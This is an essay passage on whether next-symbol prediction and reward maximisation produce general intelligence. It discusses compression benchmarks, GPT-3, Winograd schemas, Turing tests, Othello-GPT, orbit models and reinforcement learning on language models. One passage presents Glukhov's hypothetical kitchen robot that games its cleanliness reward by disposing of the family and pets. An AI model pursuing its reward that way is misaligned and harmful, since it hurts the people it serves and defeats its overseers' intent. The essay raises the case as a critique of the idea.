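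Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how well people predict English text in his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He had readers guess a hidden text one letter at a time, guessing again until they were right. In one passage, the first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters. From the number of guesses, he estimated that English has an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters. The range is wide because the number of guesses doesn't show whether a reader who guessed "e" first was 40% or 90% sure. Mahoney later simulated the guessing game with known models and estimated the value at about 1 bit per character.

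The two texts were different, so the apparently human-level score of 0.886 is not directly comparable with human performance on Shannon's text. Shannon's had only 27 symbols, the lowercase letters and the space. Enwik9 also has capitals, punctuation, tables, links, dates and the names of editors. Some of this markup is easy to predict, such as a closing tag after an opening one, but other parts, such as the editors' identification numbers, are hard.

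In *About the Test Data*, Mahoney measured the effect of markup by stripping the file down to 715 million lowercase letters and spaces. Most of the best compressors achieved about the same compression ratio on the clean text as on the original, usually within 3%, so markup probably doesn't distort the comparison much. But he ran this test in 2006, and later winners have special routines for Wikipedia's markup that wouldn't help on clean text. The file also contains a long run of near-identical articles about American towns, apparently generated from census tables.

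Other differences may matter more. A program late in the file can draw on hundreds of millions of earlier characters, while Shannon's readers saw at most a hundred. But the readers had a lifetime's experience of English, and a program starts with little more than a word list. Mahoney noted that nobody had measured how well people predict this particular file. One can conclude at most that the best compressors are somewhere in the human range.

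### What the winning program can do

Orav and Knoll's program combines 461 models, each of which predicts what comes next. Many of them look for earlier places where similar characters or words occurred. The program keeps adjusting each model's weight according to how well that model has been predicting. *fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) describes a dictionary of 44,515 words, a routine that reduces words to their stems and labels some as articles or conjunctions, and special handling for lists, links and templates.

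They also reordered the articles to put those on similar subjects close together. They used an outside neural network to convert each article into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, reduced these to a single number, and sorted the articles by it. The submitted program benefits from the network's ability to identify similar articles but doesn't include the network.

The finished archive only writes out enwik9 and cannot answer questions. The predictor inside it could generate text by picking symbols according to its probabilities, but Fraser doubts that it captures much meaning. He says winning programs exploit formatting and Wikipedia's conventions, and that nobody knows how much syntax or meaning they learn. A deeper model, such as one of how an argument develops over a page, would add more to the size of the program than it would save in compressing the text.

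A different contest gives some idea of what very small language models can write. In March 2026 OpenAI invited people to train the best model they could in ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips, with a limit of 16 million bytes. *Parameter Golf*, an account of the contest, includes a sample from one model that was asked to complete a list of ingredients for a chocolate cake. It wrote that "you need to have an infinite wooden cake".

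The transfer claim therefore fails for the best prize-winning compressors, even though their scores are in the human range. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* doesn't set the limits on size and time that a defender could blame for this failure, yet its leader, nncp, beats the prize record by only about 3%, with a total of 107,261,318 bytes, or 0.858 bits per character. The program uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but like the prize winners, it has to learn from this one file.

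Mahoney had deliberately chosen a small file. A gigabyte is roughly the amount of language a person takes in over a lifetime, and he thought using far more text would produce worse models, because a program could count how often each phrase occurred instead of learning grammar and meaning. The researchers who built large language models instead trained them on much larger collections of text.

### More text and bigger models

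Large language models have the same objective as the compressors, but their developers use far more text and do not count the size of the program. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it by giving it a few solved examples followed by a new problem and letting it continue the text, without further training for the individual tasks.

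With this method GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions right, though nobody had trained it to do arithmetic. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. But the model got only 25% of four-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones right, so it had not learned the method schoolchildren use, which works for numbers of any length. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same text, solved only about half of the two-digit problems.

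GPT-3 could also translate, answer trivia questions and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. No chess program or prize-winning compressor has shown this kind of transfer.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) connected a language model to an arithmetic coder and used it to compress images and audio as well as text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. The model could pick up patterns in kinds of data that were rare in its training. It also compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its size, or about 0.66 bits per character. Chinchilla could not win the Hutter Prize, which counts the size of the decompressor, because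 its parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the file. Its training data also included Wikipedia, the source of enwik9.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how closely compression tracks ability. They had about 30 language models from different developers compress recent web text, computer code and mathematical papers, chosen to postdate most of the models' training. They then compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematical reasoning. Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

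This is the best evidence that better prediction brings broader ability, but it comes only from large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human text. The networks that predict better also mostly had more parameters and more data. Orav and Knoll's program shows that a system can get a good compression score without gaining the other abilities.

A system can also predict well without acting usefully. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence and favours predictive ability, but finds that it does not explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. He therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions, as if completing a list on a web page. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further training on instructions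 and, more recently, with reinforcement learning.

### Winograd schemas

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test that they hoped nobody could pass by exploiting word statistics. A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The two versions have almost the same words, so a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern thought a machine that reliably answered such questions would very probably be thinking. This is a requirement claim about a simply defined problem, since each question has two options and one right answer.

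At a public contest in 2016, the best program scored 58% on similar questions, where guessing would score about 50%. On the standard set of 273 schemas, GPT-2 scored 70.7% in 2019 and GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020, both without training on the task. People score between 92% and 97%, depending on the study.

Part of that success may come from memory. Brown and colleagues found that 45% of the schemas overlapped with GPT-3's training text, although its score fell by only 2.6% when they removed the overlapping schemas. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that systems were also using accidental word associations in the questions. They collected about 44,000 new questions for *WinoGrande* and removed those a program could answer from such associations. RoBERTa, a strong model of the time, scored 79% even after training on the collection, compared with 94% for people. Later models closed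 most of that gap too.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Levesque's two co-authors, accepted that machines had passed the test but not that they had common sense, since the same models still made elementary mistakes elsewhere. They concluded that the test was easier than its designers had believed, as Hofstadter concluded about chess. Text prediction is easier to defend against this objection than chess was, because the models that passed the test could also do many other things.

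### The Turing test

A judge who knew the exact probability distributions of human and model text would be very hard to fool. Suppose a language model's average prediction loss on human text is 0.01 bits per character above the lowest possible. Each character a person writes then gives the judge an average of 0.01 bits of evidence that the writer is not the model. The judge needs 4.3 bits to reach odds of 20 to 1, which takes about 430 characters. Halving the model's excess loss doubles that length. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* extends this relationship to conversations as demanding as peer review of scientific papers. The essay estimates that a model could pass by size alone only after training that cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

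Real judges are much easier to fool. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) with 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people recruited online. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then said which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. Jones and Bergen gave some models a "persona" prompt with instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

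| Machine | Prompt | Judges who chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 21% |

A judge who couldn't tell the human from the machine would pick the machine half the time. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real humans.

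Mahoney's 1999 analysis allows for a score above 50%, and GPT-4.5 came closer to the judges' idea of a person than many people did. The persona doubled its score without adding to what the model knew, so style mattered a lot. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, did slightly better than GPT-4o. Many judges relied on small talk about daily life and opinions, and five minutes is little time to probe anyone's reasoning. The result shows that a machine can pass a fair version of the test, with a human rival present, and that passing doesn't require general intelligence.

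### Othello-GPT

Both tests measure only what a model writes. Researchers have examined networks trained on small artificial worlds to find out whether prediction makes a network represent the things its data describe.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of the board game Othello in which both sides played random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without ever seeing a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not memorised the games, because when Li and colleagues excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games that began with that move.

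They then examined the model with probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict the state of each square from the numbers inside the main network. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong when applied to an untrained copy of the model, so the probe was not just computing the board state on its own.

The model could contain a representation of the board without using it, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing the representation changed the model's predictions. They adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that a particular disc had switched colour, then had the model continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors in its list of legal moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the model records squares as "mine"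 or "theirs" for the player about to move, rather than as black or white, which allows a very simple probe to read the board.

Training a network to predict Othello moves was enough to make it build and use a representation of the board. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the moves determine its state exactly. The text of a detective story depends partly on people's motives, which no rule determines.

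### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the harder question of whether a model that predicts well has found the principles behind its data. They used the example of Johannes Kepler, who could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton, who explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides.

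Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, including those of our own solar system. They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet at each moment. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, because that force determines the planets' paths.

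The model predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues ran its predictions through a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The resulting formula was complicated and unlike Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used. When they gave a simple learner the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law. Several large language models, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to apply the right law when given the positions and some of the forces in a prompt, although their training data certainly included text about Newton.

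Vafa and colleagues tested models trained on Othello in the same way. Given a new task, these models tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves requires no other information about the board. This result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the board can be read from the network, but it means the model may not rely on the board when it learns something new. The transfer claim is about using old knowledge for new tasks.

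Liu, Sanborn and colleagues took up the orbit problem in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) and found that the outcome depends on how one builds the predictor. They had the transformer output positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a fixed list, and added noise to its inputs during training to keep small errors from building up. The model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, so that it could not fit a curve to a long history, it represented the forces instead.

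Each version of the learner solved the same prediction problem and could score well using a patchwork of shortcuts, Kepler's method or something close to Newton's. The learner's design determined which one it learned. Predicting orbits well therefore doesn't require understanding them, but a weaker claim is consistent with these results, that prediction combined with the right method tends to produce understanding. The restriction that led the learner to forces worked because the researchers already knew that a planet's motion depends only on its present state, and nobody knows the corresponding restriction for human text.

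### The objective and the data

What a model learns from predicting the next symbol depends heavily on the symbols. The orbit model learned about orbits and Othello-GPT learned about Othello. Both networks were small, but size alone does not explain why they learned something so narrow. Evo, a model that Nguyen, Poli and colleagues described in 2024, has 7 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next letter in about 300 billion letters of bacterial and viral DNA. GPT-3 was trained on about as many symbols. Evo can estimate which mutations will damage a protein and can propose new DNA sequences, but it can't add two numbers or answer a question.

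GPT-3's training text contained sums, translations, legal arguments and cake recipes. People had used general intelligence to produce them. They had also grouped things under names, chosen what was worth mentioning, and often recorded the steps in their reasoning. A system that learns to continue such text can pick up methods that would be much harder to discover from raw observations.

People supplied much of the intelligence, as they did with the sum of three cubes. A civilisation without general intelligence could state the problem "predict the next symbol", but it would have nothing to train a model on. Unlike the program that searched for cubes, though, a language model does acquire abilities that it can use on new problems.

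This dependence on human text raises the question of whether a predictor can exceed the people who wrote it. Sutskever told Patel that it might, because people could ask a good enough predictor what someone with more insight than anyone alive would write, and it could work out the answer. But the data include no writing by such a person, so the prediction score doesn't measure whether the extrapolation is right. A model that has learned what wise people sound like scores the same as one that has learned how they reason if both make the same predictions on existing text.

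## Maximising a reward

A system that learns by maximising a reward is scored on what its actions achieve, not on how closely they resemble a person's, so unlike a text predictor it gets credit for doing better than any person. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, so its training did not limit it to the level of human players. Some researchers expect the same approach to produce general intelligence in a setting richer than a board game.

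### Agents, environments and rewards

Reinforcement learning has the same set-up as AIXI: an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to make its total reward as large as possible. The environment is everything except the part that makes the decisions, so it includes the agent's body if it has one. A common version of the total gives less weight to later rewards:

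$$R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, strongly affects which plans are worth making. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent acts once a second, a reward ten minutes away has about 1/400 of the weight of an immediate one. The agent then has practically no reason to begin a task whose only reward is a year away.

Rewards can also be rare. A chess program may get nothing until the last move, which leaves it to work out which of its earlier moves deserve the credit. Many learners therefore keep a forecast of future reward, called the value $V$, and correct it after every step by looking at the prediction error:

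$$\delta=R+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before the step and $s'$ the situation after it. Suppose a program values an even position at 0, then reaches a position it values at 0.6 without receiving any reward. With $\gamma=1$, the error is $+0.6$, so the program raises its estimates of the earlier position and of the move it made there. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, describes the value as the program's intuitive sense of how well it is doing (AIhub's *What is AI?*, 2021, an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson).

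### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton and his DeepMind colleagues David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed that maximising one reward could account for every ability that people associate with intelligence. Their first example is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. It needs perception to identify good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose hiding places and memory to find them again. Because other squirrels steal, it also needs some social intelligence to protect its store, for example by bluffing about where the nuts are. All these abilities serve the one reward, so none has to be set as a separate problem.

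Their other example is an agent that gets $+1$ whenever it collects a round pebble. To do this well, it may have to recognise pebbles, travel to beaches, and learn how waves and tides move stones. To do it better, it might persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery, or found a company.

The argument doesn't depend much on the pebbles, because the difficulty comes from the world. Silver and colleagues think that many other rewards would call for similar abilities. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised pain would still have to see, move and remember. They extend the argument to general intelligence by pointing out that an animal lives through a stream of varied events rather than a list of separate tasks. An animal that eats fruit meets new trees, gets injured and lives through droughts. Over a long enough stream of such events, it must be able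 to achieve many different subgoals to maximise even a single reward.

This is a requirement claim about a very large family of problems. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error in a rich environment will in practice develop general intelligence. This conjecture is closer to a feasibility claim.

Counting pebbles is a simply defined problem, although the world it refers to is enormous. "Reward is Enough" also includes a problem that is not simply defined, in which an imagined kitchen robot is rewarded for cleanliness, "as judged by occasional human inspection". That reward depends on a person's judgement, and much of what the robot learned could come from the inspector.

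People often confuse the reward-is-enough hypothesis with the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal can be expressed as maximising the total of a single number. If the reward hypothesis is true, an engineer could write separate rewards for walking, translation and telling jokes. The reward-is-enough hypothesis says that pursuing any one of a wide range of goals would produce the other abilities too. Neither hypothesis implies the other. It might be impossible to express some human goals as maximising a single number, yet collecting pebbles could still require general intelligence. Or every goal might be expressible this way, but pursuing each one might produce only a narrow skill.

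### What the hypothesis leaves open

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They say this depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's built-in preferences, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. One example is a twenty-digit lock that gives a reward only when every digit is right. There are $10^{20}$ combinations, and a wrong guess gives no information about which to try next. They hope that useful environments are easier to learn in, as chess is, where an agent can come to recognise a promising position long before checkmate.

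"Reward is enough" also doesn't explain how to build the agent. It defines a good agent as one that collects a lot of reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and leaves other researchers to find the algorithms. Hanson complained to Sutton that the proposal left out how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton replied that it had to leave this out because it was about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

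They also accept that an agent may need knowledge it has no chance to learn. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has any experience of lions. Evolution gave the gazelle that knowledge, and designers would have to give a machine the knowledge it couldn't learn.

### Is it true by definition?

Any behaviour maximises some reward. For example, a stone maximises a reward of $+1$ for every second of lying still. If we can choose the reward after seeing the behaviour, the claim that intelligence maximises reward cannot be wrong and is therefore uninformative.

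Silver and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that a designer can produce any behaviour, such as speaking in grammatical sentences, by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They claim that language and the other abilities will appear even when the reward has nothing to do with them. That claim could turn out to be false, since an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might never learn to talk.

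In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Herbert Roitblat makes the related charge that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton came close to agreeing when he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

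The charge of circularity has some force against the hypothesis but much less against the conjecture. If "maximising reward" means doing well at every goal in every setting, as it does for AIXI, then it is just another name for general intelligence. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a learner with one fixed reward, in one environment, will acquire broad abilities within a feasible amount of experience.

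### Squirrels and kitchen robots

Squirrels seem to be a counterexample to the argument they are meant to illustrate. Natural selection has shaped them for tens of millions of years, and each squirrel also learns from rewards during its life, but squirrels can't do algebra. If squirrels maximise reward, then maximising reward doesn't require general intelligence.

Hanson asked Sutton a similar question about his cat. Sutton answered that intelligence comes in degrees and that cats are really intelligent. His answer fits the working definition of general intelligence, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful to an engineer, since a billion-dollar training run might produce something about as capable as a cat.

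A stronger reply is that real squirrels fall far short of the maximum reward. Silver and colleagues mention a nut harvester, which no squirrel has built, though one that could would never go hungry. But they also say that an agent has limited machinery, such as a fixed number of neurons, and has to act in real time. For an animal with a brain of a few grams, burying nuts may be the best available policy, and a bigger brain would need more nuts. The reward also has a ceiling, because a squirrel that is never hungry has nothing left to gain. A reward for collecting pebbles has no such ceiling, so it is a better example for a defender to use.

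The claim that maximising a reward requires general intelligence has the same difficulty with computing limits as the claim about chess. A squirrel-sized brain can do nearly as well as any brain of that size could, without general intelligence. If we lift the limit, the claim becomes more plausible, but we no longer know whether trial and error would ever find the better policy.

An agent may also be able to earn a high reward without the expected abilities. Silver and colleagues say that a kitchen robot maximising cleanliness must learn language, to predict messes from conversation, and social intelligence, to encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, and the kitchen would stay clean for ever. To prevent this, someone has to tell the robot what it must not do, and Glukhov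 argues that it cannot safely learn such rules by breaking them. The person who writes the rules, and revises them if the household changes, such as when the family gets a parakeet, is then supplying part of the intelligence.

The example shows that we can't infer the abilities an agent will develop from the abilities a person would use. It doesn't show that a clean kitchen requires no intelligence, because eliminating a whole household might take a lot of planning.

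### One number or several

Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain, safety and company. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that a single number cannot properly represent conflicts between such needs, and that an agent should receive a list of rewards, one for each objective. They accept that one number is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation.

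Their technical argument concerns weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues had suggested as a way to combine objectives. Suppose a delivery robot has three ways of driving:

| Driving style | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| reckless | 10 | 0 |
| timid | 0 | 10 |
| careful | 4 | 4 |

If speed has a weight of $w$ and safety a weight of $1-w$, reckless driving scores $10w$, timid driving scores $10(1-w)$, and careful driving always scores 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so careful driving never scores highest, whatever the weights, even though many people would prefer it.

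A defender can reply that the reward need not be a weighted sum. It could be the lower of the two scores, which is still one number, and careful driving would then win with a reward of 4, while the other two options would get 0. Vamplew and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one objective has absolute priority and the other only breaks ties. No single number can represent that preference when both objectives can take any value on a continuous scale, but one can when the number of levels is limited. If speed runs from 0 to 10, for instance, the reward could be 11 points for each whole level of safety, plus the speed.

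Their point about changing goals matters more for the transfer claim. An agent that sees only the combined number learns how good each action is for that combination. If its owner later decides that safety matters twice as much, it may have to learn again. An agent that receives separate scores for speed and safety can learn in advance how good each action is for other combinations, and can switch at once.

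Vamplew and colleagues also point to biology. For salt alone, the body has taste receptors, gut signals and detectors of salt concentration in the blood. But they accept that evolution, which produced these separate drives, optimises only for reproductive success. A defender can cite this as an example of one objective giving rise to many. When Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) restated their case under the same title, they allowed that an agent might develop its own internal list of rewards in this way, but argued that building the list in would be more practical.

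Songbirds show why a designer might want separate reward signals. The forum essay *Reward Is Not Enough* describes designing the brain of a hypothetical bird that has to learn a song and also decide how much time to spend practising. Rewarding good singing helps the bird improve its song. But a bird that sings badly needs practice most and would find it least rewarding. A single signal would therefore do one of the two jobs badly, so the designer can use one signal to train the song and another to make practice attractive.

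None of this shows that a single reward can't lead to general intelligence. Most of it concerns how to express what people want, a question closer to the reward hypothesis, and how to make learning efficient. Sutton told Hanson that he loves the simplicity of a single number and would keep it as his null hypothesis for as long as he could.

### Choosing one's own goals

People invent goals as well as pursue them. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) suggests that the ability to create new objectives may be an important part of human intelligence. It describes experiments with four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils on the walls, some within reach and some that required a jump. When an adult told the children to fetch a pencil, most took one within reach. When the adult invited them to make up a game to get a pencil, they preferred the ones they had to jump for.

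Gershman proposes that an agent could choose goals by how much better than expected it will do at them. For each possible goal, it adds up the prediction errors $\delta$ it expects along the way. If the forecast $\hat V$ stays fixed while it does this, each forecast cancels against the next, which leaves

$$U=V-\hat V,$$

where $V$ is the reward the agent would really collect. Suppose a familiar maze is worth 10 and the agent expects 10, while a new puzzle is worth 6 and the agent expects 2. The maze scores 0 and the puzzle scores 4, so the agent chooses the puzzle. Once it has mastered the puzzle, that score also falls to 0 and it moves on. An agent that simply maximised value would go back to the maze again and again.

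The agent still has to guess which goals will bring good surprises, and Gershman says the scheme is not yet a practical algorithm. He also concedes that one can always rewrite it as an ordinary reward problem by counting the agent's internal state as part of the environment, so it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues. The two-level version may make learning easier, because the agent has a smaller problem to solve once it has chosen a goal. The rule for choosing goals is only a line long, so a defender of simply defined problems could adopt it.

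### Easy paths and hard paths

Even if general intelligence were the best way for a robot to collect pebbles, training the robot with a reward for each pebble might not produce it. A robot that picks up a pebble every ten seconds collects 8,640 a day. To learn how to run a quarry, it might have to stop for a year and miss more than three million pebbles. The quarry could produce that many in a week, but a robot that learns by small improvements will first learn to bend down faster.

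In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo named two views of how often training would lead to general intelligence. The easy-paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general intelligence scores much better than anything narrower and ordinary training can reach it through a series of improvements. The hard-paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones with many tasks. On this view, training in most environments would stop at a collection of specialised skills because no small change to them would raise the score.

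Silver and colleagues lean strongly towards easy paths. They think the emergence of intelligence "may be quite robust to the nature of the reward signal", and they decline to say which environment would be best. Ngo thought the hard-paths hypothesis deserved more weight than it got, because researchers had repeatedly chosen tasks that seemed to demand general intelligence, such as chess, Go and the video game StarCraft, and ended up with narrow systems. But GPT-3 had picked up a wide range of abilities from predicting text, and Ngo agreed this was evidence that the choice of environment mattered less than he had thought.

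Evolution produced us without anybody designing the environment for it, so at least one environment can produce general intelligence. This is only weak evidence that many environments can, and so that there are easy paths, because only generally intelligent creatures can make the observation. Whether general intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in a billion, someone will be around to ask the question if there are enough planets, and everyone who asks will find that it evolved on their own planet.

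Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence for easy paths to general intelligence. Ngo's argument assumes that it isn't. But some philosophers hold that, other things being equal, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, and on that rule our existence does count in favour of easy paths.

Ngo's list of what made the difference for our ancestors includes large social groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If we needed all of them together, a designer would find it hard to reproduce the conditions. Ngo also imagined giving every animal species as many neurons as a human, without adding weight or using more energy, while leaving their bodies as they are. He expected that most species would still not be doing advanced mathematics after a hundred million years of further evolution, because many live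 alone and have little use for language, and others have no limbs that could use complicated tools.

Nobody can run that experiment, and AI developers have advantages that evolution lacked. For example, they can give a system human language instead of waiting for it to invent one. That makes general intelligence easier to reach, but it also means people have supplied part of what the reward was supposed to produce.

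### Broad competence requires a world model

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. They mean that someone who can observe only the agent's choices could estimate the probability that each action leads to each outcome.

The proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a sticky door opens it. We offer the agent a choice between two goals, both of which involve pushing the door 100 times. One is for the door to open at most $k$ times, and the other is for it to open more than $k$ times. The agent's first move shows which it has chosen. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent agent prefers "more than $k$" when $k$ is 10 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is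 50. It switches when $k$ is about 30, so we can learn the probability by finding the switching point.

An agent that makes mistakes gives a blurrier answer. Let $n$ be the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and suppose its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible (this $\delta$ is a failure rate, unrelated to the prediction error). If the true probability is $P$, the error in the estimate is at most

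$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is about 0.07. With goals a hundred times longer, it is about 0.007. For an agent that aims only at the next outcome, the method reveals nothing useful, and such an agent may not need a model.

The theorem assumes that the agent already succeeds at every goal of a certain kind, up to a certain length, in its environment. It therefore doesn't show that reward produces general intelligence, though it is sometimes taken to support that idea. An agent that maximises one reward may never have to be good at anything else, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that it can get from any of them to any other, and that the rules never change. A small grid could meet these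 conditions, and a perfect agent there would have a perfect model of only that grid.

So the theorem shows that nobody can build a broadly competent agent without a model of its environment, because the agent's behaviour would contain one whether or not anyone had put it there. It doesn't show that training on pebbles would produce a model of the tides.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

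Roitblat's main objection to Silver and colleagues was that rewards select among available alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly like a bat, however useful flying would be. Researchers can now test this objection on language models, because developers routinely train them with reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text.

In a common version, the model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so training makes the right answers ($+0.75$) more likely and the wrong ones ($-0.25$) less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

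The gains can be large. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that it had trained in this way without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a 2024 American competition paper rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training it began to write longer solutions and to go back over its steps.

Yang Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether such training adds anything new. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but when given hundreds, the original models caught up and often overtook them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a model can have an ability that rarely shows up in an ordinary test. Yue and colleagues concluded that training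 had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, and had made some rarer solutions disappear.

The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model's answers at random, and its score on a standard set of maths problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. The rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits that the Qwen model already had. SPIRAL's game training had also helped Qwen models much more than a Llama model.

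Other results suggest the opposite. Competition answers are often whole numbers below 1,000, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if another language model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. On that measure, their trained model stayed ahead of the original on competition problems even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as maths and code. The trained model usually solved some puzzles that the original failed however many attempts it had.

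The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A language model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, so every solution is in a sense "already present", but this matters only if the solution is likely enough for anyone to find. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. At every stage the reward only selected among things the model could already do, but by any practical test the result is a new ability.

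This answers Roitblat in principle, since selection can build something new if it has useful pieces to start with and rewards along the way. In these experiments, the pieces came from human text. The experiments therefore support the view that reward can extend general ability, but provide very little evidence about whether it can produce general ability from nothing.

### Learning without human examples

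In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that the next advances will come from agents that learn from long streams of their own experience. An agent might, for instance, follow someone's health for years through a wearable device instead of answering one question at a time. Such agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels, rather than from a person's opinion of their answers.

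They also modify the idea of a single fixed reward. A user might say "improve my fitness", and the system would learn how to combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number, then change the combination if the user seemed unhappy. This addresses some of Vamplew and colleagues' concerns about changing goals, but it makes the problem harder to state exactly, because the user's satisfaction is now part of the scoring rule. The essay offers a forecast and an argument, and reports no experiment that tests them.

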